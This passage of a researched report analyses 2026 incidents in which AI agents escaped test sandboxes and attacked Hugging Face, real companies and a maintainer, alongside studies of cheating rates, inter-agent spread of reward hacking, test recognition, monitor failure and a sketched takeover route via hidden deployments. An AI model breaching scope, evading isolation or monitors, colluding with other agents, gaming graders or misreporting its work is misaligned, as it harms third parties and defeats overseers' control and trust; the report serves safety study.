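OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds probing became more common during part of one training run. That run contributed to the research prototype that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Cheating in general also rose over the training runs behind the incident, although most of it was mild. OpenAI adds that people sometimes want an agent to find a hidden shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what to discourage.

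Training may also have taught the agents to look for each other. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, but in rare cases agents learned to leave messages in other shared systems when the tool was off. In the run OpenAI studied, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, while the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The prototype had trained while agents were using the first message board, so it may have had practice at unauthorised communication by July.

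OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the records don't prove it. A model that gets better at hacking during training will find more ways out of bounds even if nobody rewards it for using them. A developer could test the explanation by training two copies of a model, one with the rewards for shortcuts and one without, but OpenAI's report describes no such comparison. Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). That finding supports OpenAI's explanation, though it concerns other models.

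OpenAI's review also relies heavily on what the models wrote. OpenAI says the models were very open in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the automated scorer. But AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which covers models from OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. A search of written reasoning would miss those cases, so the true rates in training may be higher than OpenAI reports.

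The transcripts are slightly unreliable too. Wijk and colleagues checked a set of them and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent. OpenAI says no attempt it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both can be true only if those logs are separate from the transcripts.

### Impossible tasks and more time to try

OpenAI blames the Hugging Face incident on a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 percent of ExploitGym but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board, which supports the first part of that explanation.

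Bouke (2026) uses these percentages in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* to calculate that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. If the agents discussed 200 tasks, for example, they discussed 94 percent of the unsolved ones and 2 percent of the others. The ratio counts tasks without accounting for how many agents worked on each, so it doesn't show that an impossible task makes an agent 47 times as likely to misbehave. An agent that solves its task also stops working, so it has less time to find a message board.

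Agents that OpenAI let reason for much longer were also more likely to use the board. Bouke reads OpenAI's chart as showing almost no participation at the three lowest of seven reasoning-time settings and about 7 percent at the highest.

Bouke also offers a simple model of why it is risky to give an agent a lot of time on an impossible task. At each attempt, an agent may finish the task, stop safely or do something out of bounds that takes effect. If it does none of these, it tries again until its budget runs out. Suppose the task is impossible, so the agent can't finish, and each attempt has a constant chance *e* of going out of bounds and *g* of stopping safely. With an unlimited budget, the chance that the agent eventually goes out of bounds is *e* / (*e* + *g*).

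If *e* and *g* are both 1 percent, this comes to 50 percent. If the agent becomes more willing to give up, so that *g* rises to 9 percent, it falls to 10 percent. An agent that never stops will eventually go out of bounds, however small *e* is. Even with a limit of 50 attempts, an *e* of 1 percent gives it a 39 percent chance of doing so. The formula is only a rough guide, because in a real run both chances change as the agent learns more. But it helps explain why giving the agent a way to give up can be so effective.

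Experiments support this. ImpossibleBench, which Bouke reviews, uses programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of one set of these tasks, but on only 9 percent when it could flag a task for a person to look at. Anthropic's reruns of its own incidents gave a similar result.

Some models also stop without such an option. Bouke's review of 22 incidents includes a test by Irregular in which Google's Gemini broke into real systems three times. Each time, it stopped once it recognised that the target was real, which Claude Opus 4.7 did not do in its four runs. Gemini stopped only after breaking in, but its behaviour shows that capable models don't inevitably persist.

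Incidents also occur when the agent could have completed its task within the rules. Bouke found that this was true in three of the 22 cases. In six, the agent couldn't have done so, and in nine, the published reports don't include enough detail to tell.

One study compared low and maximum reasoning effort over 840 runs and found no unauthorised tool use at either level. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding about time, because the agents had tasks they could solve and the harness blocked the prohibited tools, so a violation could hardly have occurred. The agents did test the rules more often at maximum effort. More reasoning gives an agent more chances to look for a way around the rules, but it leads to a violation only if there is a way around them and a reason to use it.

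### Cheating that spreads between agents

The third part of OpenAI's explanation, messages from other agents, now has experimental support. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94 percent cheated.

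The cheating carried over to new work. Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

Vaid concludes that rejecting a cheat gives little protection once others have seen it. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected". But when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, only 34 percent cheated, about the same as the 33 percent who cheated with nobody to copy. If the experiments are comparable, a proper review may undo much of the effect of having a cheat to copy.

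These experiments make it easier to understand why over 90 percent of the board's established users joined the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents in them departed much less from their instructions. Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which an agent could reasonably take as permission to do whatever passed. Nothing OpenAI's agents had been told could justify breaking into another company.

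### What production instructions changed

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its scope while taking ExploitGym. Research models normally take such tests with short, generic instructions. When OpenAI instead used the harness of one of its products, along with that product's standing instructions to stay within bounds, the rate of these attacks could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and in its report it names the product as ChatGPT in one place and Codex in another.

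This suggests that ordinary users face much less risk than the incident implies. But OpenAI published only the ratio, so the rate could have fallen from 50 percent to 0.5 percent or from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. "Can drop" may also describe the best result rather than the typical one. Because the harness and the instructions changed together, we can't tell which lowered the rate. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the test included other agents urging the model to join in.

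A hundredfold reduction might also not be enough in a very large run. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredfold reduction would have left about seven. One agent found the exposed credentials, and one was the first to extract secrets from a server. Seven agents would have had far less help from each other, but they might still have broken in.

An independent study found a much smaller effect from instructions alone. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three different prompts and checked all 1,518 runs for cheating. With the ordinary prompt, models cheated in 33.0 percent of runs. The strictest prompt listed the banned behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, and the rate fell to 8.5 percent. That is a fourfold reduction. (Despite the study's title, one model did not cheat under the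 ordinary prompt.)

The strict prompt seemed to increase cheating in four models, but this may be chance, since each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so each comparison is between two sets of 23 runs. More worryingly, the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's own infrastructure, which is closer to what OpenAI's agents did. Kouremetis counted every kind of cheating, while OpenAI counted only attacks on infrastructure, so the two studies don't measure the same thing. Still, the fourfold figure is a better guide to what a developer can expect from a sentence or two in the prompt.

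Instructions also stop working once they are no longer in the model's context. Bouke cites an experiment in which agents broke their limits in 87 percent of runs when the harness left those limits out of its summary of earlier work. In a related experiment, restoring the original limits cut the rate of violations from 62 percent to zero. Agents that work for days go through many summaries, so the harness should copy the limits word for word each time.

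### How often models cheat

AISI published its study of cheating in its hacking tests four days before its own agents began attacking real people. AISI counts an agent as cheating if it takes a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not it means to deceive. The study ran each of five models 475 times, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026).

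All five models tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of runs (about 67). ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* gives a rate of 7.8 percent (about 37 runs) for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI used an AI monitor to find the cheating and treats its figures as lower limits because the monitor may have missed some.

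More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. AISI infers that how a developer trains a model matters more than how capable the model is, which fits OpenAI's account. Asking the models was a poor way to catch cheating, because they didn't reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

In one case, AISI gave the model open internet access and a task that it had accidentally made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure.

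Agents also cheat on work unrelated to hacking. The security startup Gray Swan tests 20 models on 25 scenarios, which it keeps private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

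Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives GPT-6.2 Astra a cheating rate of 0.8 percent, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, InternetUA reports. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be luck. Small differences among the best models mean less, because each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. Two models with quite different problems could both score 4 percent, if one cheated every time in a single scenario and never elsewhere while the other cheated occasionally in all of them.

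Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, deliberately searched for unsafe behaviour in agents that operate a computer for a user. They started with 361 slightly altered versions of harmless tasks. An AI system kept rewording each one, while keeping it innocent and realistic, until the agent did something unsafe or the search ended. In one example, a user asked for an account with limited access, and the agent weakened the login rules for the whole machine. The system got Claude 4.5 Haiku to do harm from up to 72.5 percent of its starting points. So an innocent wording that leads to harm usually exists, but an ordinary user is much less likely to happen to use it.

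| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Attempts to cheat in hacking tasks | 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 14.1% for GPT-5.4 |
| Kouremetis | Cheating in 23 hacking tasks | 33.0% with an ordinary prompt, 8.5% with the strictest |
| Gray Swan | Cheating in ordinary tasks | 0.8% to 62.8%, depending on the model |
| Vaid | Cheating in team tasks | 33% with nobody to copy, 94% after an accepted cheat |
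| Jones and colleagues | Starting points that led to harm after rewording | Up to 72.5% for Claude 4.5 Haiku |

All of these studies found that cheating is common and varies greatly between models and settings. Their estimates of how common it is differ mainly because they count different things. Looking up an answer online and attacking the test's infrastructure both count as cheating, though only the second resembles the incidents of 2026. The method of checking also affects the results, even on similar tasks. Kouremetis notes that the American standards agency NIST had found cheating in only 0.3 percent of the Cybench logs it examined.

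Of the 102 agent tests that Bouke reviewed, 87 recorded whether the agent broke a rule or a limit, but only 26 treated stopping safely as a separate result. In 79, an agent that ran out of time counted the same as one that failed. A low rate of violations in such a test could mean that the agent stops when it should, or only that it ran out of time before committing one.

None of these rates measures how often agents misbehave in everyday work. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 comes closer, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to information about how they use their best models internally. It documents 44 incidents in which agents cheated, overreached or otherwise misbehaved, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. That could be many or few, depending on how many tasks the agents carried out. METR also judged that agents inside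 these companies plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to run without anyone's knowledge or permission.

Reports from users have the same limitation. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, of which 237 involve unauthorised access. An AI classifier rated 121 of the 3,607 complaints (3.4 percent) as severe and about 79 percent as negligible or minor. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people rarely post about an agent that behaved well. Agents may also have misbehaved in ways their users never noticed.

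### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in an AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. OpenAI says that its newer models can often recognise tests too, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model can recognise a test from unrealistic data or replies from a simulated tool.

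A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic tried to measure how often Mythos 5.2 did act on it by examining the model's internal activity during audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a reviewing model judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because nobody can correct the test results for this effect without that information.

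A small experiment shows how large the effect might be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. When peralice told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. Telling the older Fable 5.1 the same thing barely changed its rate, which went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did this work in a couple of days on a single task and calls it very tentative.

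If the effect is real and general, it could make a test almost useless. Suppose a model cheats 34 percent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and 7 percent of the time when it does, and it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs. The measured cheating rate would be about 8 percent, less than a quarter of the rate in real work that the model doesn't mistake for a test.

peralice's other results also fit poorly with Gray Swan's ranking. Gray Swan gives Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same score. On a benchmark that peralice is helping to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent. On closer inspection, Fable 5.2 had also misdescribed some of its solutions, and peralice had at first taken the grader's warnings about these for false alarms. peralice now suspects that the two models exploit weak graders about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 is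 mainly better at avoiding recognisable traps.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) argues that human and AI judges both make mistakes in spotting cheating, so it plants shortcuts in the tasks and uses software to detect when a model takes them. This makes the count more accurate, but a model that detects signs of a test may have learned to avoid planted shortcuts.

Models don't always behave better when they know they are being tested. OpenAI's agents knew that they were taking a test and attacked Hugging Face partly to fool the test's scorer. Mythos 5 justified attacking real people on the grounds that everything was simulated. A model that suspects an alignment test has a reason to behave well, so the test could underestimate how often it misbehaves. A model that thinks it is in a hacking exercise may feel free to attack anything, which could lead to an overestimate.

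The disagreement also affects how to interpret the progress of newer Claude models. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that Claude Opus 5.5 held back in their reruns partly because it recognised the test. Anthropic gives more credit to better training, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both could be right. Anthropic is well placed to find out by repeating its tests with and without a line like peralice's, or by suppressing the model's internal signs of suspicion, and it could publish the difference for each model.

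## Misuse, misalignment or operational failure

Nobody disputes that people directed the 2025 espionage campaign. The disagreement is over what caused the intrusions that began in tests, where agents told to attack one target attacked another. If the test networks and prompts were at fault, developers can fix the problem with better isolation and clearer instructions. If the models were at fault, the same tendencies could appear wherever people use them, and developers also have to change how they train the models.

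### The case for operational failure

Trent (2026), in *Rogue AI isn’t rebellion. It’s obedience*, argues that the agents did what people had told them to do or had left them free to do. He compares them to a satnav that is told to reach the airport as fast as possible and plots a route through a park because nobody told it to avoid parks. He blames vague goals, excessive permissions, weak containment and poor monitoring. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what happened in AISI's test "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants wishes literally.

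The satnav comparison doesn't fit the attack on Hugging Face very well. The satnav has no information that parks are off limits, but OpenAI's agents were told to use one flaw in one target, and many of them wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope. According to OpenAI, its network controls also blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them. Trent also mentions tests in which leading models overrode people's attempts to interrupt or restrict them, which is hard to describe as obedience. Someone quoted in Scientific American runs into a similar problem by saying that the agent simply did what it was asked and then that it did so by cheating, which OpenAI had not asked it to do.

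Anthropic's July account makes a stronger case because its incidents fit the argument better. Anthropic pointed out that a model in a capture-the-flag exercise is told to attack an outside system, so Claude's attacks were in line with its task. Claude got onto the internet through a path that people had left open, whereas OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to get out. Anthropic saw no sign that any model had a goal of its own. Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and carried on, but Anthropic thought the model took the company to be part of the challenge. A model can do harm because it has false information about its situation, even if it has no tendency to disobey.

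Anthropic conceded at the time that there is no sharp line between an operational failure and an alignment failure. It also said that Mythos 5 behaved less than ideally in going to such lengths to publish its package, whatever the model believed, and that it was approaching the fixes as if Anthropic were entirely responsible. That approach makes sense for repairs, since the people who control a network should secure it regardless of what the model did, but it isn't evidence about the cause.

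Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, applies the argument to the OpenAI agents that got into government websites while doing research. He says that nothing suggests OpenAI had banned them from hacking, and that not banning it suggests OpenAI wanted to see whether they would. His evidence that there was no ban is thin. It is mainly a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discusses a review of how agents used the internet but doesn't mention what rules they had. Even if there was no ban, a researcher looking up public spending on medicines doesn't need to be told not to break into the health service's website. The Medicare site had also blocked the agent repeatedly, and the site's owner was entitled to refuse access.

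Higgins worries that blaming the agents lets the company escape responsibility. That would be a good reason to reject the diagnosis of misalignment, but OpenAI trained the agents, so it would still be responsible. Two criminologists, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), argue in *Deviant Machines*, a study of 18 incidents, that a model controls none of the conditions that shape its behaviour, so changing the model is its developer's duty. For a company that sells models, misalignment may be a more serious charge than a misconfigured test network, which affects the test, because customers may be using a model with the same tendencies.

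### The case for misalignment

A model can be misaligned without having a goal of its own if it pursues the goal people gave it in a way they didn't intend. OpenAI's report describes its agents' actions both as a by-product of trying to solve the test and as misaligned behaviour. Anthropic took a similar view in September, when it blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in models that were working on their exercises throughout.

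Anthropic rated each model's conduct on a colour scale that it calls subjective. Mythos 5 got two reds, for ignoring strong evidence that its environment was real and for disregarding whether this mattered. Opus 4.7 got one green and two yellows, although it also had a false prompt and an open network. The two models had different challenges, so their ratings are only loosely comparable.

AISI ran seven models on the same two cyber ranges, which allows a better comparison. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs, while five of the other six models took none. Open internet access can't explain that difference, since all seven models had it. Some of the other models may have been too weak to attempt anything similar, but the result is still hard to explain by the set-up alone.

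Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, has personally drawn a more alarming conclusion than the joint report did. She found more than a thousand agents working in teams, and some agents gave up their own runs to help the others. She had expected to find that a few agents had broken out separately to steal the answers.

Cotra compares this with the reward hacking that was publicly known six months earlier, when a typical case was a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. She feels that the attack on Hugging Face was more than half of the way from there to a full AI takeover. The route she has in mind starts inside an AI company:

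1. Agents set up a hidden deployment, meaning copies that run without the company's knowledge.
2. They weaken the monitoring that might find it and draw in newer, more capable models.
3. The company hands over more and more of its work to AI agents, until the hidden group controls the company and the development of its next models.
4. Governments and armed forces may by then depend on those models, which would let the group seize power.

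She wrote in late August 2026 that agents would probably be able to take the first step within six months, but she did not predict a takeover in that time.

The self-sacrifice is the best evidence against Trent's view. An agent ordered to solve its own task disobeys when it gives up its run to help strangers. But OpenAI had trained these models to work in teams, so they may have been applying that habit in the wrong place. That would still be misalignment, though it would look less like the beginning of a takeover.

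"More than half of the way" is also an impression, because nobody can measure the distance. The agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. Cotra accepts that they made little effort to hide from people, but argues that they could easily have done so if they had been thinking about human investigators. That argument is a good reason to worry about future models, but weak evidence that these agents wanted lasting control of anything.

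OpenAI, by contrast, calls the incident an "outlier scenario". This seems too reassuring. The full attack may have been rare, but agents had already shown the behaviour that led to it in May, when they built a message board during unrelated training.

### Why both layers matter

Some of the organisations involved now reject the choice between the two explanations. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. AISI says that good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. Anthropic says that Claude should behave well even when the other layers of defence fail. Together, these positions imply that containment and alignment should each be designed as if the other had failed.

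Bouke expresses the same idea as a formula. At each step of a run, the chance *e* that an agent does something out of bounds that takes effect is

*e* = *a* × *b*

where *a* is the chance that the agent attempts such an action and *b* is the chance that the attempt succeeds. Training, instructions and a way to give up mostly lower *a*. Isolation and tighter permissions mostly lower *b*. If *a* is 2 percent and *b* is 50 percent, *e* is 1 percent, and halving either one halves it.

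Two experiments that Bouke cites show why it helps to measure both attempts and successes. In one, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82 percent of runs and succeeded in 41 percent. In the other, a model attempted them in 23 of 25 runs (92 percent) and succeeded in 3 (12 percent). The second model tried slightly more often but met a stronger barrier, so counting only successes would make it look much better behaved.

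Bouke warns that the formula doesn't cleanly separate the agent from its environment. A gap in the environment's security invites more attempts, and a clever agent picks the gap most likely to let it through. Incident reports also can't be used to divide the blame this way, because they rarely count failed attempts. Bouke found that the environment had let an out-of-scope action take effect in 20 of 22 incidents, but this is hardly surprising, since a successful intrusion always needs both an attempt and a gap. The finding doesn't show whether to fix the agent or the environment first. To learn that, researchers have to change one at a time and see what happens, as Anthropic did when it reran its incidents with different information in the transcript.

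The layers also affect each other. A broken training task, which is an operational fault, may teach a model lasting bad habits. When Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training records, it found that in about one in 4,000 episodes the model had excused reckless, dishonest or destructive actions on the grounds that it was in a simulation. These episodes were concentrated in tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, and in some of those tasks a fault had removed the intended solution. The behaviour closely resembles what Mythos 5 later did on the real internet. But Anthropic found no single root cause for the model's biased reasoning, and milder forms of it didn't become more common as training went on, so a link between the broken tasks and the later behaviour is only plausible.

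Misalignment can in turn weaken containment, since Mythos 5's biased reasoning would also have misled one of Anthropic's monitors. If a model and a monitor each independently make a serious mistake once in 100 cases, both will fail once in 10,000. But if the same bad argument misleads both, they could fail together almost once in 100 cases.

Anthropic also tested the filter that reviews each action in Claude Code's automatic mode. It would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary exercise. In a small number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar again. So the value of a safeguard depends partly on how the model tends to respond when it is blocked.

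### How researchers classify the behaviour

"Misalignment" covers both an agent that takes one bad step towards the right goal and an agent that has taken up a different goal. Siu and colleagues separate the two. In one of their examples, a coding agent asked to free up storage deletes the company's live database. It is still working on the storage problem, but deleting the database goes beyond what the task allows. In another, a support agent asked to find out why one customer can't log in starts changing the password rules for other users. Its aim has shifted to one that nobody approved.

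Siu and colleagues don't discuss the 2026 incidents, but their distinction is useful for understanding them. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 were still looking for the flag when they attacked real companies, so their aim hadn't changed, but their actions went beyond it. Many of the agents at Hugging Face went further. Their task was to exploit a particular flaw, but they were now working on a general way to make any agent's cheating look legitimate. Some also took assignments from other agents, which had no authority to give them.

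Whether the aim of OpenAI's agents had shifted depends on how broadly one describes the original aim. If they were supposed to "get a good score", fooling the scorer served that aim and only their actions were wrong. A better description is that they were supposed to show whether they could exploit the flaw, since that was the purpose of the test, and by that description their aim had shifted. The difference also matters for designing monitors. A check on single actions may catch a deleted database, but detecting a shifted aim requires comparing what the agent is now working on with what it was asked to do.

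Lemieux and Abouzeid call the agents "deviant" rather than criminal because crime implies intent and guilt. By deviance they mean only a departure from a rule that somebody holds, and they require an investigator to say whose rule it was. That could be the user, the developer or an outsider whose system the agent touched. Naming the rule's holder helps when an agent satisfies one of these parties and wrongs another.

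They also rate their confidence that an agent carried out the actions separately from their confidence that the stated reason is correct. For the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's four incidents and AISI's test, they have high confidence that an agent carried out the actions and medium confidence in the stated reason. For several incidents that developers reported about their own models, their confidence in the stated reason is low. Separate ratings are worthwhile because Anthropic changed its explanation between July and September, while the account of who did what barely changed.

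Lemieux and Abouzeid take their explanation from the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued that people under pressure to reach a goal will invent a new route when the approved one is blocked. ExploitGym's unsolved tasks fit this well. AISI's test fits less well, because some agents misbehaved even when their instructions gave them a permitted route. Lemieux and Abouzeid admit that reward hacking explains much of the same evidence equally well. Their sample includes only departures that someone noticed and disclosed, and no agents that faced a blocked route and behaved properly, so it can't show that blocked routes cause the behaviour. They also left out attacks that people directed, so their scheme doesn't cover the espionage campaign.

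### Four questions for five cases

A scheme that covers every case has to start with people, so the first question in the table is who chose the harmful aim, which identifies misuse. The next two are what the agent had permission to do and what it had reason to know, because an honest mistake is different from carrying on regardless. The last is which safeguards failed.

| Case | Who chose the harmful aim? | What did the agent have permission to do? | What did it have reason to know? | Which safeguards failed? |
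|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 espionage campaign | The operators | Nothing, since no victim had agreed | Little from any single job, more from the whole | Claude's training to refuse |
| Hugging Face | The agents | Attack a practice target through one flaw, and install software packages | That Hugging Face was real and outside the task | Network isolation, monitoring and the response to alerts |
| Opus 4.7 | The test set an attack, and the model picked a real company | Attack a fictional company, with no stated limits | That the company was real, and that it might not have agreed | Network isolation and the statement of scope |
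| Mythos 5 | The test set an attack, and the model chose to publish malicious code | Attack a fictional company, with no stated limits | That the internet was probably real | Network isolation, the statement of scope and PyPI's sign-up checks |
| AISI's test | The agent | Attack the listed networks | That the maintainer was probably a real person | Limits on internet use and live monitoring |

The espionage campaign was misuse, regardless of how Claude behaved. It is less clear whether Claude was also misaligned. It did work that its training should have led it to refuse, but the operators had lied to it, and most instances were given only a small, innocent-looking job. The instances that divided up the work presumably had more context, and a careful model might have treated it as suspicious that one defensive test covered so many organisations. Anthropic hasn't published the prompts, so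 outsiders can't tell whether Claude was careless or well deceived.

**The attack on Hugging Face** is the clearest case of misalignment, because no person wanted it and the agents wrote that it was out of scope. At least one agent took the prompt to mean that only the target server was authorised. The prompt only warned that other approaches would fail, which could be read as a rule about scoring and not a ban on attacking third parties, but the agents didn't need a written ban to see that Hugging Face hadn't agreed to be attacked.

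The set-up is more to blame for the messages than for the break-in. OpenAI says it meant to keep its agents isolated from one another in most of its training and tests, but it gave them a shared login to the same server. Lemieux and Abouzeid add that the defences failed in three places: OpenAI's monitoring, its package server and Hugging Face's alerts. Stronger defences in any one of these places might have stopped or shortened the attack, but these failures don't explain why the agents attacked.

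Opus 4.7 is the hardest case to judge on permission. It spent about 1,800 actions on the correct target before it found the real company. Inside the company's system, it found users with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there. These names gave it some misleading evidence that the company was part of the exercise.

When researchers asked the model whose system it had been working on, it gave an average probability of 47 percent that the system belonged to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27 percent that it was built for the exercise, and 25 percent that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. If the model's estimates were similar during the run, it deleted records despite a one in four chance, by its own estimate, that they belonged to an unconnected company, and it should have checked first.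 However, it mostly respected a notice that denied permission and always obeyed a direct order to stay out. Operational failure therefore explains more of its behaviour than recklessness does.

Publishing a malicious package may have been the intended solution to Mythos 5's exercise, inside a simulated version of PyPI. Anthropic's July account didn't mention this possibility, which Anthropic considers plausible but isn't sure of. If it's true, the model found the intended solution but carried it out in the wrong place, which partly excuses the model and puts more of the blame on the false prompt.

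This doesn't excuse what the model did to get there, such as trying to use payment credentials. Five times, it responded to signs that the internet was real by reasoning that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. None of the five came just before a harmful action, but they suggest that the model gave little weight to whether the internet was real. Anthropic had already said in July that a human participant would probably have realised that this was no longer just an evaluation. A closed network would have prevented the harm, and so would a model with the judgement of an ordinary human tester, so neither explanation is enough on its own.

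**AISI's test** is hard to call a simple operational failure, because the sandbox worked as AISI designed it. Open internet access made it possible to deceive a maintainer, but nothing in the task suggested inventing people to do it. In AISI's later reruns, Mythos 5 kept attacking after reading that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, which points towards misalignment.

In the same reruns, an explicit order not to attack usually stopped the model, so the instructions also mattered. AISI's original prompt had no rule against deceiving people. That omission was either an operational failure or reasonable, depending on how much a tester is entitled to assume about a model's training. A human contractor who invented false identities to pressure a stranger couldn't excuse it by saying that nobody had told him not to.

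## Whether "rogue" is the right word

Journalists have described many of these incidents as the work of "rogue" AI agents. Critics object that the word blames software for decisions that people made. Part of the disagreement is about what "rogue" means, because people use it for at least three different things:

- An agent pursues an aim of its own that nobody gave it.
- An agent escapes its operators' control, so that they can no longer watch it or stop it.
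- An agent does something it has no authority to do.

Exceeding authority and escaping control can happen separately. If Maria, the penetration tester, logged in to the payment firm's server, she would exceed her authority, but she would still be working for her client, who could ring her and tell her to stop.

### Where the meanings come from

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), calls an autonomous AI system "potentially rogue" if it could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. This definition depends on the scale of harm and doesn't require disobedience. In his simplest scenario, a genocidal person orders an AI to destroy humanity and it obeys. None of the agents in the 2026 incidents came close to causing that much harm.

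Bengio thinks the most likely rogue AIs are those that pursue goals, and he accepts that an AI's own goals may be steps towards a goal that people set. One such step is gaining control over its surroundings, which helps with almost any goal. A mild version of this occurred in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the whole group. One noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

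Also in 2023, Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues listed "rogue AIs" as one of four sources of catastrophic risk, alongside malicious use, competitive races and organisational failures. They meant the difficulty of controlling agents far more intelligent than people. A year later, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research used "rogue deployment" for a model that runs without the safety measures its developer relies on. A person can create a rogue deployment too, for instance by stealing the model, so the term describes how a model is running, whatever its motives.

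The sense of "rogue" that concerns authority comes from ordinary English, in which a rogue employee is one who breaks the employer's rules. Higgins uses this sense when he says the word implies independently deciding to do something prohibited.

The meanings are easily confused. Fortune (March 2026) warned about the damage "rogue AI agents" could do. It recalled that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened to blackmail and hack a professor in 2023, and argued that newer agents could carry out such threats. A news story reposted in the forum thread *Agentic-AI/LLM 'misbehavior' or 'going rogue'* describes agents that cheated on tasks, then says METR's researchers doubted that any model could hide evidence of "going rogue on a larger scale". That wording makes cheating on a task sound like a small version of escaping human control, although an agent can cheat while its operators watch every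 step.

### Which incidents fit which meaning

| Case | An aim of its own? | Escaped control? | Exceeded its authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 espionage campaign | No | No, the operators directed it | It followed its operators, who had no authority to give |
| Hugging Face | Partly, since many agents worked on fooling the scorer for the whole group | Partly, since they got past the network isolation but OpenAI could still stop them | Yes, and many wrote that they were out of scope |
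| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | No, the network was open | Yes, though it usually said it had permission |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No | No, the network was open | Yes, despite strong signs that the internet was real |
| AISI's test | No | Partly, since an agent got around a restriction but staff could still stop it | Yes |
| Medicare statistics | No | No, it had live internet access | Yes, after the website had repeatedly blocked it |

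No investigator has reported an agent with a lasting aim of its own, so the most alarming meaning fits none of these cases well.

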